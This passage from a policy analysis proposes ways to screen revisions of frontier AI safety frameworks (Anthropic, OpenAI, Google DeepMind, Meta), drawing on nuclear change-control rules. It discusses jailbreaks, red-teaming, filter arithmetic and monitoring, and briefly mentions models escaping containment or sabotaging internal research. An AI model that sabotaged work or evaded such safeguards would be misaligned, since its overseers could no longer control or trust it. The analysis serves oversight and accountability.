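The first two exemptions depend on earlier approvals by the NRC. AI developers have few equivalent approvals, so these rows will rarely apply until outside reviewers have built up a record of decisions.

The row on repeated text is useful now because developers are moving commitments into companion documents. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy called for plans to audit its security program, and Anthropic expected those plans to include sample-based audits of its controls and periodic tests by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 dropped the passage. The nearest text Zhu found was in the company's compliance framework, which describes controls as "regularly tested and independently reviewed". That description is too general to count as a repetition,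 so the deletion should be flagged.

"Clarification" needs a stricter definition than the one in the nuclear rule. In version 1.0, Anthropic promised security strong enough that states could not steal the weights of an ASL-3 model "without significant expense". In the changelog for version 2.0, it wrote that it had "clarified which actors are in and out of scope". Version 2.2 excludes state programs that specifically target the company.

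A reviewer can test the claim that an edit only clarifies the framework by looking for a counterexample, meaning a model, attacker, date or piece of evidence that would have failed under the old wording but passes under the new. One example is a state program that targets Anthropic and can steal the weights cheaply.

### Anthropic's pause commitment

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* describes the company's original commitment to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" as perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect". Version 2.0 of the policy replaced this commitment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk".

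The new clause is stronger than its best-known phrase suggests. Interim measures must provide "the same level of assurance" as the ASL-3 standard while being faster or simpler to implement. Anthropic's examples are blocking some of a model's answers and moving its weights to an isolated network. If an interim measure protects as well as the full standard, a pause adds little. If no interim measure is adequate, version 2.2 requires the company to withdraw the model or, if security fails, delete its weights. Under version 1.0, executives would only have met to decide whether to delete the weights of a model that had passed a threshold during training.

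Version 2.2 is weaker than version 1.0 mostly in how soon safeguards must be in place and how they must be shown to work. Suppose Anthropic discovers in March that a model it has already released needs ASL-3 safeguards, which will take until June to put in place. Under version 1.0, it would stop offering the model to new customers and check existing uses for serious risks. Under version 2.2, it could keep adding customers if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judged that an interim measure, such as more sensitive monitoring, was as good as ASL-3. They would have to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but the clause sets no deadline and doesn't subject interim measures to a test like the red-teaming (simulated attacks by testers) required under the full standard.

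Some critics thought the original promise was already weak, and *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* argues that the policy never strictly required a pause. Version 1.0 partly supports this, since it let Anthropic resume training after a false alarm, but the company had to stop first. The revision needs a flag because it changed the default while safeguards are unfinished from stopping to continuing with substitutes.

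A second critique is that the new policy covers fewer threats. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* points out that the old policy was about "containment", which included the risk of a model escaping by itself, whereas the new one covers only "security" against theft. It concedes that this made little difference at ASL-3. Version 1.0 considered such models unlikely to survive in the outside world, so the change would matter more for later, more capable models.

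### Anthropic's exclusion of insiders

In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated and all state-compromised insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security standard covers. Anthropic had promised controls against "most insider risk" in version 2.1, but in version 2.2 it promises them only against "basic insider risk".

This change is larger than it sounds because Anthropic defines sophistication by access, not skill. An employee counts as a "sophisticated" risk if they have lasting access to systems that process model weights or can request temporary access. The standard therefore covers only employees without such access, which excludes those with the best opportunity to steal the weights. The footnote does not give the number of excluded employees.

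Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the standard's biological and chemical scenarios involve many people using an unguarded model. This is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a prompting method that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so the company thinks these employees add little to the risk. Second, in its AI research scenarios, the danger is mainly that a model sabotages work inside the company, which does not require theft.

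The second reason is sound for the scenarios it describes. The first is incomplete because one thief can supply many users. Having few possible thieves therefore makes a theft less likely but no less harmful. If an employee copied the weights and published them, Anthropic could not fix the problem the way it can patch a jailbreak.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May. *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025) dates the announcement of ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 to 22 May, eight days later. Opus 4 was the first model that Anthropic released under the standard. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes applying the standard as a precaution, since the company had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3.

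Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* confirms that the policy requires stronger safeguards by default in such cases, so the narrower footnote still mattered for this release. The old footnote would have applied to Opus 4 if Anthropic had not narrowed it the week before.

The timing does not prove that Anthropic would have failed the old standard. To find out, a full evaluation could check how many employees could request access in May 2025, and whether the controls in place would have stopped one of them from copying the weights. Anthropic called version 2.2 "a minor revision" on its policy page, which may have been accurate if five employees could request access, but not if five hundred could.

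### Meta's release rule and DeepMind's safety cases

In version 2, Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" as the rule for models at its "high" risk threshold. It will release such a model only if it has "strong additional evidence" that its safeguards can resist attack and reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

How much the rule changed depends on how one reads the old version. Version 1.1 also directed Meta to "implement mitigations to reduce risk to moderate levels", and may have allowed the company to release the model once it had done so. On that reading, version 2 makes an existing route to release explicit and requires better evidence. On the stricter reading, a model that reached the high threshold had to stay inside the company, and under version 2 it no longer has to. Zhu coded the change as a weakening that also contained a strengthening.

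The flag should remain until Meta explains which reading it followed. The full evaluation should also address what evidence would be strong enough, because the quoted rule doesn't specify a success rate for attacks. This question matters most if a developer plans to release a model's weights. Anthropic warns in version 2.2 that fine-tuning can probably bypass or remove safeguards, so a model with released weights may be unable to pass its red-teaming tests.

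Google DeepMind's edit affects what happens after the first approval. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for a particular use. DeepMind used to promise to update the case through red-teaming, but now it says safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary".

The two rules could require identical safeguards on the day of release, but their effects differ once attackers improve. If a new jailbreak reduces a filter's success rate from 99% to 80%, testers would probably have found it under the old rule. Under the new rule, DeepMind has to decide that an update is necessary, perhaps without the red-teaming that would have revealed the problem.

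DeepMind could reasonably want to avoid repeating tests when nothing relevant has changed. A fixed maximum interval between tests would allow for that while still catching gradual decline. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for example, requires the company to review and reapprove its ASL-3 safeguards at least once a year.

### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Some developers reserve the right to lower their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. Anthropic at first refused to do this. Version 1.0 of its framework allowed it to move a model to a lower safety level if, for example, society's defenses against biological attack improved. The availability of other companies' language models did not count as a reason, because Anthropic wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom". It foresaw loosening its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing toward imminent catastrophe,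 and only in consultation with governments.

By version 2.2, Anthropic had a broader exception. The company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures and in a way that seriously endangered the world. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to regulate. The clause set no limit on how far Anthropic could lower the safeguards.

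OpenAI's clause in version 2 has firmer conditions, including that its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI must also "rigorously confirm" what the other developer has done and share information to support its claim to be safer. Google DeepMind added a similar provision in version 3.0. It allows deployment decisions to take into account marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to what competitors' models already create.

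OpenAI reasons that an unprotected model elsewhere raises the risk to everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can reduce it. Whether that justifies lowering those safeguards depends on which models attackers use. Suppose developer A's filter stops 99% of attack requests, developer B's stops 90%, and attackers send 1,000 requests in total. If they all use B's model, 100 succeed, and A could weaken its filter without changing the result. If they divide their requests equally, 55 succeed. If A then lowers its filter to 92%, which is still better than B's, the total rises to 90.

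Attackers may split their requests because they do not know which model is easier to misuse, or because A's model is more capable. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully rise would rule out the reduction in the second case if OpenAI estimated attackers' behavior correctly. Its condition about staying more protective than the competitor would not rule it out.

Each developer that lowers its safeguards also gives the next one a reason to do the same. GovAI similarly worried that other companies would use Anthropic's 2026 revision "as an excuse to weaken their commitments".

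A reviewer should flag any clause that lets a developer lower its safeguards by citing a competitor's model. The reviewer should do this when the developer adopts the clause and again each time the developer uses it, even though using it does not change the framework's text. At adoption, the full evaluation can consider the clause's conditions before anyone is under pressure to release a particular model. But reviewers cannot check which competitor the developer cites or how far it lowers its safeguards until it uses the clause. At that point, the developer should identify the competing model, state the old and new levels of protection, estimate the effect on total harm and set a date for reconsidering the reduction.

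The flag at use should also cover less obvious ways of reaching the same result. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other factors. A competitor's weakly safeguarded model could therefore make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without OpenAI formally lowering its requirements, and it is unclear whether the conditions on public acknowledgment would apply.

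### When a detailed rule becomes an outcome

Edits are hardest to classify when they replace a list of specific measures with a result the developer must achieve. Anthropic did this to its ASL-3 safeguards in version 2.0, explaining that it wanted to adapt them "more flexibly" as its understanding improved. The table compares four of the original rules with version 2.2 and with what the company reported for Claude Opus 4.

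| Version 1.0 | Version 2.2 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| World-class experts spend at least "many dozens of hours" on red-teaming per topic | Red-teaming shows that realistic attackers are "highly unlikely" to get very useful help consistently | Red-teaming during development and before release, plus a bug bounty |
| Testing covers at least biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks, and hacking | Safeguards are robust to misuse of "the capability in question" | Real-time filters initially cover only biological weapons |
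| Anthropic or its customers keep inputs and outputs for at least 30 days | "Any necessary retention of logs" | Monitoring "subject to retention and privacy constraints" |
| Anthropic fixes weaknesses promptly, for example in half the time in which catastrophe could occur | Anthropic fixes them "promptly enough" to prevent a meaningful increase in danger | Anthropic aims to strengthen its filters "within days to weeks" |

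Flexibility had benefits. Version 1.0 required classifiers or similar tools to detect misuse. By 2025, Anthropic had classifiers that could block dangerous answers as the model produced them, and it paid outsiders to find ways around them. A company that followed the old list exactly could have spent dozens of hours on poor tests and still complied. OpenAI made a comparable argument in version 2 when it stopped judging safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the protected model. It called that method "flawed" and now assesses how well each safeguard works.

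But a commitment to an outcome can permit almost anything if nobody can tell whether the developer has achieved it. Anthropic declined to set a pass mark for red-teaming, arguing that the right one depends on how well it monitors use and how quickly it responds to jailbreaks. OpenAI sets an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard when it prepares a deployment, so the framework does not specify the level. OpenAI also calls its example safeguards illustrative, so it has not promised any particular one.

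The same edit may also make the required result easier to achieve. Version 1.0 required that world-class experts be unable to get information that would significantly enable catastrophic misuse. The standard in version 2.2 refers to attackers with realistic resources. A model that only a leading expert could jailbreak might fail under version 1.0 but pass under version 2.2.

Nuclear regulation offers a way to separate the two possibilities. Under the eCFR rule, the test for a change to a quality-assurance program is whether it reduces the licensee's commitments. For a change to an emergency plan, the test is whether it reduces the licensee's ability to perform a necessary function in an emergency, and the licensee can proceed without approval only if it keeps an analysis demonstrating no such reduction. The first test suits screening, and the second suits full evaluation.

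Replacing a detailed rule with an outcome should always raise a flag, because the developer no longer promises the specific measure. In the full evaluation, the developer could show that the new measures work at least as well as the old ones. For each deleted measure, it would state whether the measure is still in use, what has replaced it and how testers compared the two. It should also say in advance what result would count as failure and what it would do then. An outcome such as "At most 1 attack in 100 succeeds during two weeks of expert testing, or we do not release" could be stricter than the list it replaces.

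For Anthropic's logs, the comparison would be simple. Investigators can trace a slow attack only if the records go back far enough, and Anthropic's own analysis concludes that help with biological weapons would usually involve repeated interactions over a long period. If Anthropic still keeps the records for at least 30 days, it could restore the 30-day minimum.

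## Screening for shifts in who decides and who can check

A revision can change what happens to a model by giving the decision to someone else, even if every threshold and safeguard stays the same. A filter that stops 96 of 100 attack requests fails a standard of 99 whoever reads the result, but a security engineer and a head of sales might disagree about whether it is "robust". For each material change, the reviewer therefore asks whether it shifts the power to decide or the ability to check the decision to someone less suited to have it.

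A framework distributes five such powers:

- judging that a model has reached a capability threshold;
- accepting safeguards as sufficient;
- granting exceptions;
- amending the framework;
- seeing the evidence.

When responsibility for a decision or a check moves, the reviewer compares the old holder with the new one on four points. The new holder may be less independent of commercial pressure, for instance because their bonus depends on the launch. They may know less about the evidence. They may be harder to identify, so nobody outside can tell who made a decision. Or they may be harder to overrule, because nobody has the authority or because the people who have it hear about the decision too late. The reviewer flags the change if the new holder is worse on any of these points. For example, a decision might move from the security team to a board that is more independent but knows less about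 the evidence.

A revision can also remove a power by removing the rule it was part of. Anthropic's first policy relied on evaluations specified in advance, which the board had to approve. Version 2.0 replaced them with a general argument that a model is far enough from the threshold. Anthropic gave a sensible reason, that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand, but the board still lost its say over what counted as evidence.

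### Who holds the powers now

The table shows the arrangements under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026), and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2) and newer Frontier Governance Framework.

| Power | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging thresholds | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Not named |
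| Accepting safeguards | The same two officers, sometimes with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Leadership, advised by the group and overseen by a board committee | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Granting exceptions | The Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy | Leadership, by the same route | The "function" can clear small releases without a full capability assessment |
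| Amending the framework | The board, on the two officers' proposal and after consulting the Trust | Frontier Governance Framework only: the legal department runs the process, and the board committee oversees material updates | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies" review updates |
| Seeing the evidence | The public sees redacted reports; at least 200 employees see full ones | The public sees findings with each frontier release | Governments may receive information about serious unmitigated risks |

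At Anthropic, two officers hold most of the powers. The Responsible Scaling Officer's right to make "judgment calls on policy interpretation" can work like a right to grant exceptions, because the officer can interpret a rule as not applying. Both officers are easy to identify, but one of them runs the business. The board and the Trust ordinarily receive a risk report only after both officers have approved it. But the board and the Trust must also approve the report if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that other companies' models already create the danger.

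Anthropic has some checks on the two officers. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and if a report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one board member must receive it. About once a year, an outside party reviews whether the company followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were right.

The Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's board can overrule OpenAI's executives. It "may reverse a decision or mandate a revised course of action", according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). The foundation has appointed Paul Christiano, who worked at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to the committee. Agreements outside the framework also give independent judgment some protection. Not For Private Gain (2026), an advocacy coalition, describes a concession to the attorneys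 general of California and Delaware that requires the company's directors to consider only its mission when they make safety and security decisions. If a revision moved a decision from directors to executives, that duty might no longer apply.

The Frontier Governance Framework has its own amendment procedure. The Safety Advisory Group and various executives may propose updates, the legal department decides which are needed, and the company presents material updates to the board committee "for oversight", which is weaker than asking for its approval. A reviewer should not assume that this procedure also governs the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI is now rewriting.

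### Google DeepMind's unnamed "function"

Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025), "appropriate corporate governance bodies" had to approve the company's response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. DeepMind's examples were its AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council would also periodically review how the company was implementing the framework.

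Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) no longer names any of the councils and instead requires the "appropriate governance function" to accept the safety case before a model that has reached a critical level goes into use. Zhu coded the change from named councils to this phrase as a weakening.

The stronger grounds for a flag are that response plans no longer have a stated approver and that the AGI Safety Council's periodic review has gone. The difference between the two phrases is a weaker ground. Version 2.0 already left safety cases to an unnamed "corporate governance body", so readers lost no name there, although a "function" could be a single manager and a "body" sounds like a group. DeepMind had also introduced the three councils with "such as", which makes them only illustrations under Zhu's own rule. Version 3.0 is stricter in one respect, because the function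 must also approve large internal deployments of models that reach a critical level for AI research.

DeepMind's announcement did not disclose this. On the strict reading, it identified none of the 17 changes that Zhu coded as weakening, removing or relocating a commitment in that revision. The changelog for version 3.1 then reported that DeepMind had "included description of our internal governance structure". That description is three sentences long and calls responsibilities "clearly defined" without defining them. A member of GovAI's team, writing in a personal capacity in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* (2026), objects that it doesn't establish who can block a deployment or what happens when internal teams disagree. The post also notes that the framework now refers to "Google" instead of "Google DeepMind". An outsider therefore cannot tell whether the governance function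 consists of the laboratory's safety researchers or the parent company's compliance staff, who would bring different expertise.

Who holds the function matters more now because version 3.1 lets the holder grant an exception. If the holder finds the remaining risk acceptable, DeepMind may give a model to a small number of trusted testers without first assessing its critical capabilities. A small private release limits the possible harm, but the holder must judge the risk without the assessment designed to measure it.

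Some other developers are vague about this too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) finds that recent frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack "clear decision authority".

### Do named bodies go stale?

A company could defend generic wording by saying that it reorganizes more often than it revises its framework. If it merges two councils, a framework that names one of them will refer to a body that no longer exists. The nuclear exemption for generic job titles allows for such changes, but only if the title makes the function clear.

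"Appropriate governance function" fails that test because it could describe the chief executive, a lawyer or a council of scientists. "A council that can stop a release and whose members do not manage products" would remain accurate after most reorganizations and still give readers the information they need. The company could list the current members on a dated web page.

Speed is a better argument for central authority. If a jailbreak starts spreading on a Saturday night, customers are safer if one executive can withdraw the model than if a council has to meet on Tuesday. But this supports letting one person stop a model, not release one, because a company can launch a wrongly delayed model a week later but can't recall weights it has published. The reviewer should therefore flag an edit that lets fewer people approve a release, but not one that lets more people halt it.

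Central authority can also make responsibility clearer, since members of a committee can each blame the others. A full evaluation might conclude that one accountable executive is better than a committee that never objects, but the reviewer would first need to know how often the committee had objected and what happened when it did.

### OpenAI's advisers and its preparedness team

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is advisory in both versions of the Preparedness Framework. The Beta describes it as bringing together "expertise from across the company" to help both leadership and the board. Version 2 describes a group of "OpenAI leaders" that advises leadership, while a board committee oversees the resulting decisions.

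The same people might fit both descriptions, and a designated committee is easier to hold responsible than a whole board. But version 2 does not name the group's members, so outsiders cannot tell whether any of them are also responsible for launch dates. It also matters whether the committee sees advice that the leadership has rejected, because it can hardly reverse a decision without knowing that the experts disagreed. The change needs a flag until OpenAI answers both points, which it could do by publishing the group's membership and sending every rejected recommendation to the committee.

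Power can also move without any edit to the framework. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was no longer on the committee, which made its oversight more independent. A reorganization in the summer of 2026 is harder to assess. In the Beta, OpenAI had assigned a Preparedness team to run evaluations, monitor and forecast risks, and combine the results in regular reports to the advisory group. According to *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that the company disbanded this team at the end of July and divided its work among existing teams.

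OpenAI disputes the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson said, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story. Neither side disputes that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for areas such as biology and hacking.

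Constantin concludes that no single team now has the whole picture. If that is right, OpenAI could more easily miss dangers that span several subjects. A model slightly below the thresholds for both hacking and biology might help someone steal a laboratory's unpublished research and then use it, yet each specialist could correctly report that the model had not reached the threshold in their subject. But Jain can combine the specialists' findings, and people who work alongside the model's developers may understand it better than a separate team would.

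A reviewer can flag the change without deciding whether "disbanded" is the right word, because the baseline includes practice and the undisputed facts concern who is responsible for assessing risks. The full evaluation should establish who now writes the combined report for the advisory group, and whether a specialist can raise a concern with the group without Jain's agreement. It should also establish who holds the post of Head of Preparedness, which the Frontier Governance Framework lists as one of those who may propose amendments.

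### Why less disclosure raises a flag

This section covers access to evidence as well as decision-making powers because outsiders need the evidence to check the answers to all the other screening questions. Suppose the developer in the utility example reports that its model broke into 12 of 40 networks, with refusals turned off and hacking software supplied. Outsiders can see that 12 is above the warning level of 10, and they would notice if the next report no longer mentioned the software. If a revision lets the developer report only that a model "remains within acceptable limits", they can't tell whether the tests have become easier, the buffer smaller or the filter less effective.

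The timing of disclosure matters too. Google DeepMind aims to inform governments if it judges that a model has reached a critical level and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety. Under this commitment, officials would hear about a model only after DeepMind had reached the conclusion they might have wanted to check. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI makes a broader promise to keep publishing its findings with each frontier release.

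Anthropic publishes far more than either commitment requires, so its redactions deserve attention. For its *Pilot Risk Report* (2025), a trial run for its risk reports, Anthropic gave all the redacted text to METR, an internal Stress-Testing Team and technical employees more broadly, and asked the first two whether the redactions were appropriate. It again gave technical employees broad access to the redacted text of its February 2026 report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In its full risk report that month, it withheld an entire appendix, including the title. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* drew on five passages missing from the public version and on answers to more than two dozen questions.

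In July 2026, version 3.4 narrowed employees' access to Anthropic's risk reports. The company had promised to share fully unredacted reports with all employees who have regular clearance. It now promises them to at least 200 employees and gives the rest a minimally redacted version. Anthropic explained that some information is both material to its risk assessment and highly sensitive, especially as its workforce grows. This is a fair concern, since each additional reader makes a leak more likely.

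But employees who see the full report also help check whether its redactions go too far. Anthropic must obtain an external review if a report covers models past its threshold for automated AI research and the redactions prevent outsiders from judging its conclusions. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each declare that the redactions do this, and Anthropic expects employees who have seen the full report to speak up if the redactions do. Fewer employees can now do so. The minimum number of readers also stays at 200 however large the company becomes, which would be 10% of a workforce of 2,000 but 2.5% of 8,000. The policy doesn't specify who chooses them. Anthropic could address much of the concern by reserving some of the places for people who did not work on the report.

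Version 3.4 also confirms that Anthropic may divide an unredacted report among several external reviewers, as long as each part goes to at least one of them. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Dividing the report lets the company use specialists, but a reviewer who reads only about safeguards cannot judge whether they are strong enough for the capabilities described in another part. The change needs a flag unless at least one reviewer reads the whole report.

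Other changes that year improved outside checks and do not need to be flagged. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to disclose the existence of each redaction, as it had already done in its previous report. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the right to regular briefings and a say in choosing external reviewers, in addition to its power to request a review.

The reports are also more candid than some readers expected. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the commentator thezvi (2026) writes that the August 2026 edition contains a lot of new information, some of it alarming, that Anthropic did not have to disclose. He calls it a moderately positive update "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it", an assumption that only someone who has read the unredacted report can check.

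## Whether improvements elsewhere can excuse a weakening

Revisions often improve some commitments while weakening others. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, for instance, let fewer employees read full risk reports but required the company to disclose every redaction. When the screening test flags a weakened commitment, the developer may reply that improvements elsewhere make up for it. The test needs a rule for when to accept such offsetting.

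### Three possible rules

Under the strictest rule, no improvement elsewhere could offset a weakening. This rule is easy to apply, but it would block some sensible trade-offs. Suppose the developer in the utility example replaces a filter that stops 99 of every 100 attack requests with a cheaper one that stops 97, then adds a second filter that stops 90% of whatever gets past the first. The share of attack requests that succeed would fall from 1 in 100 to 0.3 in 100, but a reviewer who could consider only the first filter would have to treat the change as a loss.

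Under the loosest rule, a reviewer would consider only whether the new framework is safer overall. That is the question most people care about, but nobody can answer it quickly. The reviewer might have to weigh a smaller safety buffer against better security before anyone had analyzed either change, and the two have no common unit. A developer could also avoid analysis by adding something attractive to every revision.

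Under the proposed test, the reviewer ignores improvements during screening, so every flagged weakening gets a written analysis. In the full evaluation, the developer can argue that an improvement makes up for the weakening. The developer with two filters could make that argument in a page.

### Mixed changes at nuclear plants

Nuclear engineers also ignore improvements when they screen. A change with both good and bad effects goes to full evaluation, which focuses on the bad ones, according to NEI (2016), a discussion draft on digital equipment that repeats much of the industry's general guidance. The size of the bad effect does not matter during screening either. In one of the draft's examples, a plant's safety analysis relies on an emergency diesel generator starting within 12 seconds. A new relay that slows the start from 10 seconds to 12 needs no evaluation, but one that slows it to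 13 does, even if new calculations show that the plant would still cool the reactor core and meet its dose limits. The engineers can use those calculations only in the evaluation.

Licensees also cannot trade one criterion against another in the evaluation. According to NEI (2000), an increase in the likelihood of an accident "cannot be compensated for by additional mitigation of consequences". A licensee that makes a pipe break more likely therefore needs NRC approval even if it also strengthens the containment building. The screening questions for AI frameworks serve the same purpose as these criteria, so a reviewer should not let a favorable answer to one question offset an unfavorable answer to another.

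The guidance lets engineers assess two changes together if one makes the other necessary, as when an upgraded pump needs a different supply of cooling water, or if both are meant to solve a single design or operational issue. Otherwise they must assess each change separately, even if they make them at the same time.

A test for AI frameworks should treat two changes as linked only when one makes the other necessary. For example, a developer that switches to a new hacking test may need a new warning level because the scores are on a different scale, so the two changes should be judged together. A shared issue is too loose a link for policy documents, since a developer could describe almost any two edits as part of "modernizing" its framework.

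Engineers may also weigh strengths against weaknesses when answering a single question. When they estimate how likely a software fault is to disable several systems at once, thorough testing can make up for a lack of operating experience, according to NEI (2020). But they are not allowed to use this kind of assessment when they replace the systems that shut down the reactor or start its emergency equipment.

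### The arithmetic of two layers

Suppose a developer tests its models for a dangerous ability and also runs a filter on every model it releases, whatever the tests find. The tests miss 10% of dangerous models, and the filter fails on 5% of them. If the two fail independently, 10% × 5% = 0.5% of dangerous models get past both. A revision then makes the tests cheaper and the filter better, so that the tests miss 30% of dangerous models and the filter fails on 2%. Now 30% × 2% = 0.6% get past both.

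The developer could truthfully announce that it had cut filter failures by more than half, even though the new framework is slightly worse than the old one. For the new framework to match the old one, the filter could fail on at most 1 dangerous model in 60.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the layers fail independently, and on which models get the filter.

| Share of dangerous models that get through | Old framework | Revised framework |
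|---|---|---|
| The layers fail independently | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| The filter fails only on models that the tests also miss | 5% | 2% |
| Only models that the tests catch get the filter | 14.5% | 31.4% |

Layers can share a weakness. If a developer uses the same classifier to score test answers and to filter outputs, anything the classifier fails to recognize as dangerous may get past both layers. In the worst case, every filter failure involves a model that the tests have already missed, so the two layers together fail as often as the filter would alone.

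If the old framework already had this problem, the revision is an improvement because the share falls from 5% to 2%. But if the revision creates the problem by replacing an independent filter with one built on the test's classifier, the share rises from 0.5% to 2%, which is four times as many dangerous models, even though the new filter performs better than the old one. NEI similarly treats it as adverse when a nuclear plant licensee replaces the separate analog controls on two feedwater pumps with digital controls that run identical software, because a single fault could then disable both pumps.

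The last row of the table is closer to how frameworks usually work, because a developer applies its required safeguards only after it finds the capability. A model that the tests miss gets no filter. The old framework lets through the 10% of dangerous models that the tests miss plus 5% of the other 90%, or 14.5%. The revised one lets through 30% plus 2% of the other 70%, or 31.4%. The revision more than doubles the number of dangerous models that get through, even though the exchange looked almost even.

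A full evaluation therefore needs to estimate how often both layers fail on the same model. The developer could train some models to have the dangerous ability without telling the testers which ones, see which models the tests miss, and then try the filter on those.

### What Anthropic exchanged in version 3.0

The most disputed trade-off so far is in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026. Anthropic had described the old policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced this with a promise to delay only under narrower conditions. It also moved protection against theft by state-level attackers into the recommendations for the whole industry. As GovAI points out, Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, so the protection it gave up was against future models.

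In return, it added four things. The best developed are the Risk Reports, in which Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. It must acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. Each report must also describe notable departures from the safeguards in the previous one.

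The second addition is the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. One goal is to keep central records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for signs of misconduct by people or models. Anthropic describes the roadmap's items as public goals rather than "hard commitments", and says it will try not to make them easier simply because it cannot meet them.

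Anthropic also promised external review of some Risk Reports. The reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and they receive a report with only legally necessary redactions. Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, and they may criticize the company as long as they don't disclose its confidential information. The review is mandatory only for heavily redacted reports on models past the threshold for automated research.

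If a competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to do so, but it will not necessarily delay a model in the meantime.

### The debate over the exchange

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends it mainly by arguing that the old commitments were doing harm, and relies less on these additions. He argues that nobody knew enough in 2023 to say what a company should do years later, and that a rigid promise based on a bad guess can force it to do the wrong thing. He also argues that the promise distorted risk assessment, because declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold could have triggered a pause, which gave the company a reason to conclude that it hadn't.

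Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would persuade others to stop, because the evidence of danger may be too ambiguous, as Anthropic found in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those results do not show that the risk is high, and a long laboratory trial was also inconclusive.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change instead of quietly breaking its promise later, but objects that people had relied on the promise. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, had dismissed a critic by insisting that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who considers version 3.0 an improvement, concedes that the early policy and many employees' statements made the commitments sound much firmer than they turned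 out to be, which he calls "pretty poor judgement".

thezvi argues that if Anthropic can withdraw its best-known commitment when circumstances change, its new ones are only statements of intent. A promise to publish reports would then compensate for less than its wording suggests. He also quotes Chris Painter of METR, who likes the reports but worries about the loss of the old thresholds. A threshold creates a single moment at which to stop, and without one, a series of reports could describe slowly rising danger but never set off an alarm.

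GovAI's first reaction to the revision was negative, because a company without the pause commitment is more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. Its concern was limited, partly because it had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. GovAI became more positive after a closer look, because it thinks the reports and the roadmap make Anthropic more transparent and help compensate for the loss of that commitment, although Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. GovAI thinks the revision's overall effect will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies react.

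### The record since February 2026

Anthropic has carried out much of what it promised. It published a Risk Report with the new policy and another in August, which thezvi himself found more informative than it had to be. METR reviewed the section on automated research before any rule required a review. In October, Anthropic completed its roadmap goal on finding ways around its own safeguards. This record supports GovAI's hope that the additions would have real content, though one completed goal is weak evidence that public targets work as well as binding ones.

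Karnofsky's argument about incentives also has some support. In November, Anthropic said in its share filing that it had met its threshold for doubling the pace of AI progress. Under the old policy, a similar statement about a model could have required far stronger security or a pause, so the company would have had more reason to avoid making one. But companies have legal reasons to be candid in such filings, and Anthropic did not apply the statement to its newest model.

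The record also gives some support to the argument that the new commitments are soft. Less than five months after version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic weakened part of what it had offered in exchange when version 3.4 narrowed employees' access to the Risk Reports. Version 3.2 had strengthened another part by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews.

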